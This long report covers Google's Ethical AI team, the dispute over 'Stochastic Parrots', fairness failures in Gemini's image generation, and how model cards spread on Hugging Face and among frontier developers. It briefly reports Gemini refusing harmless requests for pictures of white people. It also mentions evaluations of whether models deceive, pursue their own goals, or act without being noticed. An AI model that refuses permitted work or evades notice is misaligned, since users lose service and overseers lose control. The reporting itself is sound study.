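The team had even less power over Alphabet's other companies. In spring 2020, Gebru wanted to study a dataset that Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, had released publicly. She wanted to know whether Waymo's technology detected pedestrians of all skin tones equally well, and how it handled people with wheelchairs or canes.

Google's lawyers asked the researchers to talk to Waymo first. Waymo employees then asked why the researchers were interested in skin colour and what they would do with the results. The meetings dragged on for months before the work could go ahead, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg.

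A Waymo spokeswoman said the company wanted any conclusions to be "reliable, meaningful and accurate", and that it used a range of sensors and methods to reduce the risk of bias. The concern about accuracy is fair, since a test of camera images alone could misrepresent a car that also relies on other sensors. But Waymo kept the right to decide whether the researchers could publish. The study continued after Gebru left, and in spring 2021 it was still possible that nobody outside Alphabet would see the results. Researchers elsewhere could study the same public data and publish without Waymo's permission.

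### Control over the team's papers

Gebru told Bloomberg that she sometimes published papers to get around resistance inside Google. A paper could attract outside attention, which could then lead to changes at the company.

Google also controlled publication. Employees had to put every paper through an internal review before submitting it elsewhere, and in 2020 the company added a second review for "sensitive topics". Reuters reported in *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020) that researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing subjects such as face analysis or categories of race and gender. In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to portray its technology negatively.

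Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020) reported that the sensitive topics also included self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. These topics covered much of the Ethical AI team's work. One senior manager told the researchers behind a study on recommendation systems to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that they need not hide the real challenges.

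### Fairness changes in Google's products

Google made its products fairer during these years, but teams other than Ethical AI did most of the work. The last column of the table shows how strongly the evidence connects each change to the Ethical AI team.

| Change | Date | Who made it | Measured result | Link to the team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining of Perspective's toxicity classifier | 2017–18 | Jigsaw | Total gap in false positive rates fell 29% in a research test | Weak: the team documented the improvement |
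| Gender-specific translations | December 2018 | Google Translate and Google Research | 95% fewer unprompted gender choices, Turkish to English, after a 2020 update | Not established |
| No gendered pronouns in Gmail's Smart Reply | By 2020 | Gmail | None published | Strong |
| Face recognition limited to public figures | 2019 | Google Cloud | None published | Strong |
| Model cards for Cloud services | 2019 | Google Cloud | Test results published in the cards | Strong |
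| Removal of gender labels from Cloud Vision | February 2020 | Google Cloud | None published | Plausible |
| Monk Skin Tone scale | May 2022 | Google's later responsible-AI organisation, with Ellis Monk | Users found it more inclusive than the older scale | Indirect |

Smart Reply suggests short answers to emails, and it had defaulted to "he" when a message mentioned an engineer. Someone from the Ethical AI team had a quiet chat with an engineer on the product. That led to further conversations and the removal of gendered pronouns, so the model no longer had to predict gender.

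The team's help with face recognition probably cost Google some revenue. Amazon and Microsoft had sold general face recognition services for years, including to the police. Google's service recognised only public figures, and the company offered it only to vetted media customers. The evidence for the team's part in both decisions comes from Simonite, whose sources included the team's former leaders.

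The translation feature has the best published measurements. The Turkish pronoun "o" can mean "he" or "she", and Google Translate used to choose between them based on patterns in its training data, often making doctors male and nurses female. From December 2018, it offered both a feminine and a masculine translation of such sentences. The first system reduced the number of gender choices that the source text did not justify by 60%, according to Google, and a new method in 2020 raised that to 95%. For Hungarian, Finnish and Persian, the reduction was at least 90%.

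In February 2020, Google told customers that Cloud Vision, its image-labeling service, would label people as "person" instead of "man" or "woman", because nobody can reliably infer gender from appearance. The team may have influenced the decision, since it had been advising colleagues on when to record gender, but Google's notice cited the company's AI Principles.

Ellis Monk, a Harvard sociologist, designed the skin tone scale, which has ten shades. The older Fitzpatrick scale, which Buolamwini and Gebru used in Gender Shades, has six. A finer scale makes disaggregated evaluation more precise, and Google used Monk's to check image search and photo filters. By then Gebru and Mitchell had both left. The scale continued their line of research, but it isn't evidence that they influenced products while they were at Google.

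### The arguments of "Stochastic Parrots"

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), the paper that led to Gebru's departure from Google, reviewed earlier research rather than reporting new experiments. It asked whether language models were becoming too big. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2019, and its Switch-C had 1.57 trillion in 2021.

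One argument was about carbon emissions and who is harmed by them. Bender and her co-authors cited an estimate that training one model, including an automated search for the best design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. They asked whether it was fair for people in the Maldives or flooded parts of Sudan to be harmed by the emissions from English-language models when nobody was building similar ones for Dhivehi or Sudanese Arabic.

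The 284-tonne figure, the paper's most striking number, was far too high. Dean and other Google engineers calculated later in 2021 that the real emissions from that search were about 88 times lower, partly because the original estimate was based on a misunderstanding of how the search worked. The error does not weaken the paper's questions about who benefits.

The argument about training data connects most closely to the team's other work. Each step in making a collection of web text favours some people over others, so even a huge collection does not represent everyone equally. GPT-2 was trained on pages that Reddit users had linked to, and a survey had found that 67% of American Reddit users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Filtering can make this worse. The filter for one large dataset removed any page with a word from a list of about 400, mostly to do with sex, so it probably removed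 harmless pages by and for gay people.

Bender and colleagues used the term "documentation debt" for the problem of datasets that are undocumented and have grown too big to document afterwards. They proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and collect only as much data as they can describe. No leading developer of language models works this way. Google's summaries of its own training data, for example, are vague.

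The paper's title comes from its argument about meaning. A language model learns which words tend to follow others, but its training text contains only the form of language. Bender and colleagues argued that the model therefore has no access to meaning, and that readers supply it themselves because they are used to text written by people. They called the model a "stochastic parrot" because it joins sequences of words according to probability. If they were right, high scores on tests of understanding might lead researchers in the wrong direction.

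This part has aged worst. Google's Gemini models now power AlphaEvolve, which has designed algorithms that made the company's data centres more efficient, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Useful new algorithms are hard to reconcile with the idea that a model haphazardly repeats patterns. People still disagree about whether such systems understand anything, but scaling them up was not a dead end for research.

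The warnings about harm depend much less on that question. Fluent text can spread stereotypes, help extremists recruit, reveal private information from the training data or hide translation errors. In one case, Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Bender and colleagues stressed that nobody is accountable for the truth of machine-written text, and asked whether developers could watermark it. Google has since released a watermarking tool, though nothing suggests that the paper prompted it.

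### How Gebru left

Both sides agree on the main events. Gebru submitted the paper for internal review on October 7, 2020, and it was approved the next day, according to Vice. The authors then sent it to a conference. In November, Megan Kacholia, a vice president in Google Research, told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of its Google authors.

On December 1, Gebru offered to take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future work. Otherwise, she would leave after making sure her team was stable. Google refused and ended her employment the next day.

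Dean gave the company's account in an email to staff, which Platformer published in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the deadline, although reviews needed two weeks, and had submitted it without waiting for feedback. According to Dean, reviewers from several departments then found that it did not meet Google's standards. He wrote that it discussed the environmental impact of large models but ignored newer research on efficiency, and that it raised concerns about bias without covering recent ways to reduce it. He also wrote that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met her demands, and that the company had accepted her resignation.

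According to Gebru, the normal process had worked until someone overruled it. In an email to colleagues, she wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comments and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before she started writing. For two months, the staff only asked for updates. Managers then gave her about a week to retract the paper and would not tell her who had objected. Her manager, Samy Bengio, was allowed to read her a list of criticisms but not to give her a copy. She sent a six-page response asking how she could revise the paper, but Google still insisted on a retraction.

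Several researchers told Bloomberg that Google enforced the two-week rule unevenly. Authors usually address criticisms about missing research by revising the paper, and the conference's reviewers accepted this one. Dean may have been right about the gaps, but they don't explain why Google demanded a retraction or refused to discuss changes. Google told Simonite that managers had withheld details because they feared Gebru would spread them around the company.

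Google and Gebru still disagree about whether she resigned. MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that she raised the possibility of leaving only if Google rejected her conditions, and that she wanted to negotiate a date after her holiday. Kacholia replied that Gebru's employment should end sooner. She also objected to Gebru's email urging colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because nothing changed. Neither "resigned" nor "fired" covers both Gebru's conditional offer to go and Google's decision to remove her immediately.

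Critics suspected that Google wanted to protect a profitable technology. Fortune (2020) pointed out that Google was already using a large language model in parts of its search results, and one employee told Simonite that research met more resistance the closer it got to search and ads. Others suspected a turf war with responsible-AI teams that had closer ties to products. Simonite could not establish who made the decision or why. More than 1,400 Google employees signed a protest letter.

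"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" appeared in March 2021 with four names instead of seven, one of them "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". According to the acknowledgments, an employer had required some authors to remove their names.

### Mitchell's dismissal

After Gebru left, Mitchell used a script to search her own work email for examples of discrimination against Gebru. Google locked Mitchell out of its systems in January 2021 and fired her on February 19. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*).

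Mitchell's lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. A person familiar with the case told Bloomberg that the material she was sending to personal accounts included emails she had exchanged with Gebru about discrimination. Mitchell may have broken a security rule while gathering evidence against the company, so the two accounts can both be true. Outsiders can't tell whether Google would have punished another employee as severely for the same thing.

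On the day Google fired Mitchell, Dean apologised to staff for how he had handled Gebru's exit, and the company said it would start grading executives on diversity goals, according to Bloomberg. Bengio resigned in April.

### Marian Croak's centre and the promise of 200 people

In February 2021, Google put most of its responsible-AI teams under Marian Croak, a vice president who had managed the reliability of its services. She had also sat on an internal panel that reviewed advanced technology and had told Gebru that the "Stochastic Parrots" project sounded interesting.

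Google's managers promised that by July they would change how the company reviewed research, and teams began testing a questionnaire about the risks of each project, according to Reuters' *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021). Dean also gave lawyers a permanent role in reviewing sensitive research. Some researchers thought this made things worse. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher at Google, complained that lawyers had toned down the description of problems in another paper on language models and removed references to Google's own technology.

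In May 2021, Croak announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and increase their funding, but set no deadline. A year later, Google would not give Tech Brew staff or funding figures, but Croak said the teams were still growing. Hanna, who had left in February 2022 to join Gebru's institute, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". She also called the review process arbitrary, because a paper's fate depended heavily on who reviewed it. Google declined to say whether it had changed the process.

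Tulsee Doshi, the organisation's head of product, thought the merger had given responsible AI clearer leadership and more visibility. The merger also made shared tools easier to build, including one to automate more of the production of model cards and data cards. Dylan Baker, an engineer who left with Hanna, thought product teams had little incentive to change anything for ethical reasons. Both could be right, because the research division was better organised but still had no power over launches.

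Google reorganised this work again in 2024. In January, it broke up Responsible Innovation, the group that reviewed projects against the AI Principles, and moved most of its members to Trust & Safety, the division that deals with abuse of Google's products. In April, Pichai moved the responsible-AI teams in Google Research to Google DeepMind, to bring them closer to the people building the models. This also put the staff closer to important decisions, but DeepMind had its own, older tradition of safety work.

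### Gemini's pictures of people

Between those two moves, Google had its most public fairness failure since the "gorillas" error. Its Gemini app had started generating pictures of people in early February 2024. Users soon found that it drew Black and Asian people as Nazi-era German soldiers and refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google paused the feature on February 22.

Prabhakar Raghavan, then in charge of Google Search and other products, explained the next day that two things had gone wrong. Google had tuned the model to show a range of people when asked for football players, for example, but had not accounted for requests where a range made no sense. The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature in August 2024 with a newer model, at first only for paying users.

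The simplest documented test by group would probably have missed the historical errors, because the diverse soldiers would have improved the score. A tester who asked for 100 doctors and 100 football players, then counted the men, women and skin tones in the pictures, would have seen a varied mix and concluded that the tuning worked.

The factors section of a good model card covers any condition that could change the model's performance. For an image generator, that should include the type of request. A tester could compare general requests ("a doctor"), requests that name a group ("a white doctor") and requests with a historical setting ("a German soldier in 1943"). The correct range of people differs for each type. Even a few dozen historical requests would have exposed the error, but only if someone had thought to include them.

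The refusals were much easier to catch, because a tester can send the same request with "white", "Black" and "Asian" in turn, count the refusals and see the gap immediately, without having to decide what a fair picture looks like. Mitchell argued in Time magazine that the underlying failure was that Google had not worked through beforehand how people were likely to use the system. The section on intended uses in her model card is meant for that work.

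Documentation alone would still not have been enough. Google has not published its pre-launch tests, so outsiders don't know whether it missed the problem or found it and launched anyway. If Google did find it, a model card would have helped only if someone with the power to delay the launch had read it.

### Fairness in Google's 2025 and 2026 reports

Google's yearly reports on responsible AI give a rough idea of its priorities. The 17-page *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025) repeatedly describes the company's tests as covering "safety, privacy, and security". Its policy section mentions unfair bias once, as something Google aims to minimise through "neutral and inclusive design principles". Of the 19 recent publications the report lists, one has "biases" in its title, a paper on health equity.

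The same report describes tests of Google's Gemma models on two bias benchmarks, BBQ and WinoBias. Google says the results were within acceptable thresholds but gives neither the results nor the thresholds. The report also devotes a page to model cards, which it credits to "a Google research paper in 2019" without naming Mitchell or Gebru. It reprints the full model card template, including the line for intersectional results, but contains no such results for any model.

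The 16-page 2026 report does not discuss unfair bias or differences in error rates between groups. The closest passage is about eye screening for Aboriginal communities in rural Australia, which concerns access to medical care. The report does cover frontier risk, with a case study on Gemini 3, a description of the Frontier Safety Framework and its new threshold for harmful manipulation, and a page of research on risks from future systems. It also has sections on AI agents and cybersecurity.

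These reports are partly publicity, and a missing topic doesn't prove that Google has stopped working on it. But the change in emphasis matches a change in the company's AI Principles. Avoiding unfair bias was one of seven commitments in the 2018 version, and since February 2025 it has been part of a longer sentence about testing and safeguards.

The 2026 report also describes who can now stop a launch. A forum at Google DeepMind approves new models, and central risk reviewers check the applications built on them. A separate council of senior managers and Alphabet board members advises on the long-term risks and benefits of general AI. The Ethical AI team never had the authority to stop a launch, but the report does not mention differences between groups as something these bodies consider.

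## How far model cards spread among open models

Outside Google, model cards became most common among open models, which anyone can download and modify. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of these models, made the card part of the page where people download a model.

### How Hugging Face uses the card

On Hugging Face, each model has a repository, a folder of files with its own web page. The model card is a text file in that folder called README.md, which the site displays on the page, according to Hugging Face's *Model Cards*. The file can start with metadata, a block of software-readable labels for the licence, language, task, training datasets and base model (the existing model that the developer started from). The rest is ordinary text.

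Developers benefit from having a card because its metadata makes their models easier to find. Visitors can filter models by task, dataset or base model. Many of the software libraries used to build models also add metadata when a developer uploads a model, so a card can exist before anyone writes text for it.

Model cards are still optional. Hugging Face's *Building a model card*, part of the company's online course, recommends filling in as many sections as possible but doesn't require any of them.

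Hugging Face's *Annotated Model Card Template* asks for most of what Mitchell and colleagues wanted, including out-of-scope uses, bias and results for each group. It divides the writing among a developer, a project organiser and a "sociotechnic", such as a lawyer or sociologist who can analyse a model's effects on society. Someone who uploads a model alone is unlikely to have a sociologist to consult. The template also notes that developers mostly use the evaluation section for overall benchmark scores.

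### Mitchell's part

Hugging Face recommended model cards before it hired Mitchell in 2021. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in Bloomberg's *Fired from Google after critical work, AI researcher Mitchell to join startup* that about a quarter of the 20,000 projects on the site already had one. Mitchell's first job at Hugging Face was to build tools for checking datasets for bias. She told Bloomberg that she wouldn't have to "shoehorn in" ethical processes, and Delangue said he wanted ethics to be part of everyone's job instead of a separate team's.

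In 2022, Mitchell published Hugging Face's *Model Card Guidebook* with her colleagues Ezi Ozoani and Marissa Gerchick. It included a new template, instructions for each section and a tool for writing cards without programming. With it, she helped decide what the site asks developers to write and made cards easier to write. It is unclear how much she increased the number of cards, because automatic uploads were also creating them.

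### Why one study found 67% and another 99.6%

Liang and colleagues found that 43% of about 75,000 models on Hugging Face had a card in October 2022. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg counted 1.86 million models and found cards for 67% of them. The 1,247,149 cards they analysed had a median length of about 238 words. A few very long cards, including one of about 2.8 million words, raised the average to 436 words. The shortest card had 11 characters.

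In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) looked only at the 500 models with the most downloads in January 2026 and found cards for 498 of them (99.6%).

The figures differ mainly because Laufer and colleagues counted every public model, including experiments that hardly anyone else used. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* found that only 3% of the 2.9 million models in a 2026 snapshot had more than 100 downloads. In 2022, the 43% of models with cards already accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Popular models probably come more often from companies and research groups that want to explain their work.

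Laufer and colleagues also found that almost every model with a known parent or offspring had a card. The finding is partly circular, because developers use the card to record a model's parent.

### What the cards contain

Liang and colleagues searched 32,111 cards from 2022 for keywords that indicate each section:

| Section | All cards | 100 most-downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
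| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had trained a model, and far fewer discussed how well it worked or where it failed. The test results they gave were usually overall scores. Only 8.1% of the sections on uses discussed misuse or unsuitable uses. The wording of 542 of the 639 sections on environmental impact matched the templates of two model-building tools, so software had apparently written them.

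More recent studies disagree widely about how many cards discuss safety or limitations. Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025), in *AI Transparency Atlas*, found something about safety tests in roughly 65% of 100 varied cards. Other estimates range from 10% to 75%, largely because the researchers chose different models and counted different things:

| Study | Sample | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
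| Rao and colleagues | About 450,000 cards, 2024 | A section on risks | 14% |
| Mamirov and colleagues | 100 cards, 2025 | Any mention, even a superficial one | Safety tests, about 65%; bias and fairness, about 60%; out-of-scope uses, about 60% |
| Chae and colleagues | 500 most-downloaded models, 2026 | At least one safety keyword | 75.2% |
| *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* | 97,940 models with over 100 downloads, 2026 | Information that a software tool could extract | Limitations, 16.7%; safety risks, 9.8% |

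Chae and colleagues searched model cards for terms from a US government list of AI risks. They found terms about information security in the cards of 288 models and terms about harmful bias in 183. These counts are easy to misread because a card that only warns that a model "may generate harmful content" counts as much as one that reports a thorough test. Chae and colleagues complain that safety sections often give such warnings without explaining what the developers tested or how the model failed.

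Many warnings are also copied. Of the 64,000 risk sections that Rao and colleagues found, only 2,672 were unique, so each text appeared about 24 times on average. Some repetition is reasonable, since versions of the same model can share a limitation, but a copied section is poor evidence that someone examined the model it describes.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* gives each model a documentation score, which averaged 54 out of 100. This average overstates how complete the cards are, because 20 of the points are for basic fields that were always present. The part of the score based on model-card information averaged 19.5%. Almost every model had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions were more than placeholder text.

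The tool probably missed some information as well. It found no statement of intended use for any of the models, which is hard to believe because Hugging Face's template has a section for it. Inconsistent headings make this kind of search difficult. Mamirov and colleagues found 947 different section names in the documents they studied, including 97 for information about a model's use.

Reading the cards avoids this problem but limits the sample. Puhlfürß examined ten cards, five that earlier studies had praised and five for models popular in early 2025. All ten discussed the quality of the data, training or results. Four of the praised cards and two of the others assessed the risks of using the model. None explained how the developers would keep the model accurate over time.

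Mitchell and colleagues considered results for each group of people the core of a model card, but none of these studies reports how many cards include them. The closest evidence comes from Bhat and colleagues, who found that few documents include measurements to support their discussion of ethics.

### A trial of better cards

Liang and colleagues chose the 42 models for their download trial from the 5,000 most downloaded. Each of the 42 had either no card or one of 100 words or fewer. A co-author who worked at Hugging Face wrote new cards, which averaged about 600 words and took 40 minutes each.

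The researchers published the cards in two batches in November 2022. They compared average weekly downloads in the three weeks before and after, and did the same for 92 similar models whose cards they did not change.

| | Models | Change in downloads | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | 26 | +2.2% | −1.5% to +5.9% |
| Second batch | 16 | +29.0% | +10.6% to +47.5% |

Downloads of the comparison models rose by 2.4% in the first period, about as much as downloads of the models with new cards, and didn't change significantly in the second. The evidence for a benefit therefore comes entirely from 16 models.

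Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the first batch. This explanation is weak because Thanksgiving also fell within the three weeks after the second batch, and the comparison models were tracked over the same holiday. Chance or differences between the models could explain the results just as well. The trial was also too short to show whether any increase lasted.

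*Learning From the Best* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a larger study, compared the most popular 10% of 66,909 models with the bottom 80%. The popular models had longer cards, with more code examples and links to research papers. But the researchers did not change any cards, so they could not test whether better cards make models more popular. Popularity could instead lead to better cards, because a developer with many users has more reason to write a detailed one. A large company can also do so more easily.

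### When someone changes the model

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. It changes the model's parameters, so the test results in the original card may no longer apply. Suppose a company fine-tuned the smile detector from the model cards paper on photos of its young staff. The detector might get better for them and worse for older men, but the original card would still show the old error rates.

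Someone would need to test the new version and write a new card. The original developer often doesn't know the new version exists. The person who made it knows what they changed, but may not have the original test set or know much about the original training data.

Laufer and colleagues traced 146 models back to a single language model, IBM's Granite 3.1, over five generations. Most of the models derived directly from it were quantized versions, which store its parameters less precisely to save memory. Quantization can also affect performance, and Hugging Face advises developers to document the difference.

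Documentation tends to get thinner with each generation. On average, a parent model's card was about twice as long as the card of a model derived from it, and about 30% of derived models had cards labeled as automatically generated. A short card can be adequate if it links to the parent's card and explains what changed. But users can't tell from the link whether the parent's test results still hold for the derived model.

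Licences also differed in 15% of the 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models that Laufer and colleagues compared. Google's licence for its Gemma models, for example, requires anyone who passes on a modified version to include the same agreement. When developers of derived models replaced that licence, they most often chose Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences that have no such requirement. Some of these changes may therefore have broken the original terms.

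Besides fine-tuning existing models, developers also train a model on the output of other models, or use another model to judge its answers during training. Chae and colleagues call the influence of these other models "hidden heritage", because cards rarely describe it in a standard way. If a model refuses certain requests, a user can't tell whether its developers chose this behaviour or it came from another company's model.

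### What the critics propose

Chae and colleagues want developers of open models to publish a safety card. It would list the models that influenced the new one, including any that supplied artificial training data or feedback. It would also explain who or what shaped the new model's safety behaviour, how the model responded to realistic attempts at misuse, and when its safeguards failed. Benchmark scores would be optional.

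Chae and colleagues also want clearer rules on use. Only 106 of the 500 models in their study came with an acceptable use policy, which lists prohibited uses. Alibaba has such a policy for its Qwen models, which made up 19% of the sample, but neither their cards nor their licences mention it. Most Qwen models have an Apache 2.0 licence, which grants broad rights and, according to the researchers, does not legally allow extra restrictions on use. They propose a revised version of that licence that includes the policy.

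To keep information from getting lost when someone modifies a model, they suggest that repositories automatically copy details of its origins to each new version. Developers could also sign cards cryptographically, which would show who wrote a card and whether anyone had altered it, but not whether its contents were true or still applied after fine-tuning.

One objection is that compulsory disclosures, such as privacy notices, often fail to inform people. Chae and colleagues reply that model cards are for readers with more technical skill. This is only partly true, since many of the analysts Crisan and colleagues interviewed struggled with an ordinary card. Another objection is that developers would still be describing their own models. Chae and colleagues accept this and recommend outside audits and checks by repositories. They have not yet tested whether their proposals would reduce misuse.

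Their safety card also gives less attention to fairness, the Ethical AI team's main concern. It deliberately avoids such "abstract principles" in favour of facts that a reader can check. The distinction is odd, because readers can also check measures of fairness, such as a model's error rate for older men.

Mamirov and colleagues have similar priorities. They want 20 to 30 standard fields for important models, in a format that software can read. They have also built a system in which three language models grade the documentation, at a cost of less than $3 for 50 models. Their scoring gives tests of fairness and bias 3 points out of 100, and a section on critical risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and child safety, 20.

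### What a thin card is still good for

Even a card without test results can help someone decide whether to use a model. The licence indicates whether a business may use it, and the name of the base model tells readers where to look for fuller documentation. If the developer has released a newer version, the card can link to it. These details take little effort to provide. Chae and colleagues found that 85% of the 500 models they studied had an explicit licence.

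In a small study by Hugging Face, the information participants prioritised included the model's licence, task, training data, bias and limitations, and code for using it.

Researchers also use the metadata. Laufer and colleagues built their family trees from developers' entries for the base model, and used them to identify licence changes across hundreds of thousands of models. If a widely used model turns out to have a serious flaw, the same entries could help find models that may have inherited it, except those whose developers left the entry blank.

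## What frontier developers now put in their cards

People who use a model from Google, OpenAI or Anthropic usually can't download it or inspect its training data, so the developer's card is one of their few sources on how the company built and tested it. These cards now cover much that Mitchell and colleagues did not plan for in 2018, such as tests of whether a model can help someone make biological weapons. They often leave out separate results for different groups of people, which were the core of the original proposal.

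### From model cards to system cards

OpenAI adopted the format early, publishing a short model card for its language model GPT-2 in 2019 that credited the paper by Mitchell and colleagues. In March 2023, it released GPT-4 with a "system card" of about 60 pages. More than 50 outside experts had tried to get harmful answers from the model. The card compared answers from an early version with those from the released version.

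A system card covers a model together with its safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers. A model might explain how to make a poison, for example, but a filter could catch the explanation before the user sees it. Readers need test results both with and without the filter, because testing only the model would make the product look more dangerous than it is, and testing only the product wouldn't show what could happen if someone got past the filter.

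Meta had earlier used the term "system card" for a different kind of document. Its first system cards, in 2022, explained to the public how several models work together in a product such as Instagram's feed. For its Llama language models, Meta kept the model card's name and shorter format.

Anthropic called its documents "model cards" until early 2025, when it switched to the term "system cards". The Claude 4 card, published in May 2025, was about 120 pages long and included a lengthy assessment of whether the model might deceive people or pursue goals of its own.

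Model cards have grown longer partly because a chatbot has no fixed list of tasks and developers test it for many kinds of danger. But Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards of one or two pages, and a 120-page card is a poor fit for most of the readers they had in mind.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both reported scores on BBQ, a multiple-choice test of stereotypes, in their cards. Readers can compare these scores between versions of a model, but the test doesn't show whether the model gives one group worse medical advice than another. The results by group in a model card were meant to show something closer to that.

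### The late card for Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a model card. Tulsee Doshi, head of product for Gemini and previously for Google's responsible-AI organisation, told TechCrunch that the release was "experimental". She said Google had already tested the model for safety and would publish the card when it made the model generally available.

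On April 2, a Google DeepMind spokesperson gave Fortune a similar assurance about testing and described the model card as "forthcoming". Fortune (2025) reported a week later that the card still hadn't appeared. The magazine noted that Google had promised at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish its models' capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, and to be open about its risk assessments.

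The six-page card came out in mid-April, about three weeks after the model. Peter Wildeford of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called it very sparse and argued that outsiders could not use it to check whether Google was keeping its promises. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, saw signs of a "race to the bottom" on safety and transparency. Other experts noticed that the card did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

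In August, 60 British MPs and members of the House of Lords signed an open letter organised by the campaign group PauseAI. They accused Google of breaking its Seoul commitments and setting a dangerous precedent. They wanted the company to count a model as deployed once the public can use it, set a timetable for publishing safety reports and name the outsiders who test each model. Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that its models, including Gemini 2.5, go through rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

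The reply addressed whether Google had tested the model, but the letter was mainly about when it published the results. A late card isn't evidence that a company skipped its tests, but it leaves users without the results while they decide whether to rely on the model. Google had opened this model to people with free accounts within days, and for them the label "experimental" made little practical difference.

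Google updated the card on June 27, ten days after it made the model generally available.

### The Gemini 3 Pro card and the nine original sections

Google used to publish model cards on a separate website, modelcards.withgoogle.com. They are now on Google DeepMind's site, which lists more than 50, including cards for music, video and robot models. The card for Gemini 3 Pro is dated November 18, 2025, the day Google released the model, so the company avoided another delay.

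Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) is eight pages long. Google describes it as more informative than its earlier cards, particularly about training data, distribution and intended uses. It has eight sections of its own, but most of the nine in the original proposal have some counterpart:

| Original section | What the Gemini 3 Pro card provides |
|---|---|
| Model details | Type of model, inputs and outputs, but not its size |
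| Intended use | Coding, multi-step tasks, long documents and algorithm design; four categories of prohibited use |
| Factors | No equivalent, though some tests cover several languages |
| Metrics | Benchmark scores, with the methods on a separate web page |
| Evaluation data | Types of benchmark, but no description of the prompts in the safety tests |
| Training data | Kinds of source, but no named datasets and no breakdown by group |
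| Quantitative analyses | Benchmark scores and changes in safety scores, with nothing by group |
| Ethical considerations | Content rules, attempts to make the model break them, and safeguards |
| Caveats and recommendations | False statements, slow responses, users who get around the safeguards, and worse performance in long conversations |

Without the section on factors, which would list the groups that might get different results, readers can't tell whether Google tested for differences between groups and left out the results, or never tested for them.

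The section on ethics and content safety comes closest to the Ethical AI team's concerns. Google's rules for Gemini forbid hate speech, harassment and four other kinds of harmful content. The card gives results for five automated tests, each as a change from Gemini 2.5 Pro in percentage points:

| Test | Change |
|---|---|
| Harmful content in text answers | −10.4 |
| Harmful content in several languages | +0.2 |
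| Harmful content in answers about images | +3.1 |
| Tone of refusals | +7.9 |
| Unjustified refusals | +3.7 |

Google explains in later cards that lower is better on all of these tests except tone. If the same applies here, the model improved on two measures and got worse on three. Google reports that its staff reviewed the cases where the model did worse by hand and found that nearly all were false alarms or not serious.

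Readers can learn very little from a relative score about how often a model fails. A fall of 10.4 points could mean that harmful answers dropped from 12% of test prompts to 1.6%, or from 50% to 39.6%. Readers also can't add up the changes from one card to the next, because Google keeps revising its tests and warns that the results aren't directly comparable with those in earlier cards.

The figures also combine results for all groups, so they wouldn't reveal whether a model that produces less hate speech overall produces more of it about one religion. Unjustified refusals would be especially easy to break down by nationality, as Kashif and colleagues did for Llama 3.1, because Google already counts them automatically.

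The last page covers severe risks and is more specific, giving some of the counts behind Google's conclusions. A table lists critical capability levels, the thresholds at which Google thinks a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. Gemini 3 Pro reached none of them, but its cybersecurity results were enough to trigger an early warning. It solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges in an older set and none of 13 in a newer one. It also solved three of 11 challenges that tested its awareness of its own situation and one of four that tested whether it could act without being noticed.

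### Newer Gemini cards

Some of Google's 2026 cards contain less information on their own. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026), the card for a cheaper model released in August, refers readers to the Gemini 3.6 Flash card for the model's architecture, training data, data processing, hardware, software, acceptable uses, safety policies and approach to safety evaluation. In September, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) described another model, based on 3.7 Flash.

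This is reasonable when nothing has changed. It avoids repetition and saves a lot of work at a company whose list has 16 entries for Gemini models dated between February and early November 2026. But readers have to consult several documents to understand one model, as users of fine-tuned open models do. Reuse can also leave mistakes in a card. The Gemini 3.7 Flash results compare the model with 3.6 Flash, but a footnote to the same table refers to a comparison with Gemini 3 Flash.

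The Gemini 3.7 Flash card compares the model's scores with those of its predecessor and three competitors on 18 benchmarks, from coding to legal work. It still reports safety results only as changes from the previous model, all between about −0.5 and +1.2 points, and it has no results by demographic group.

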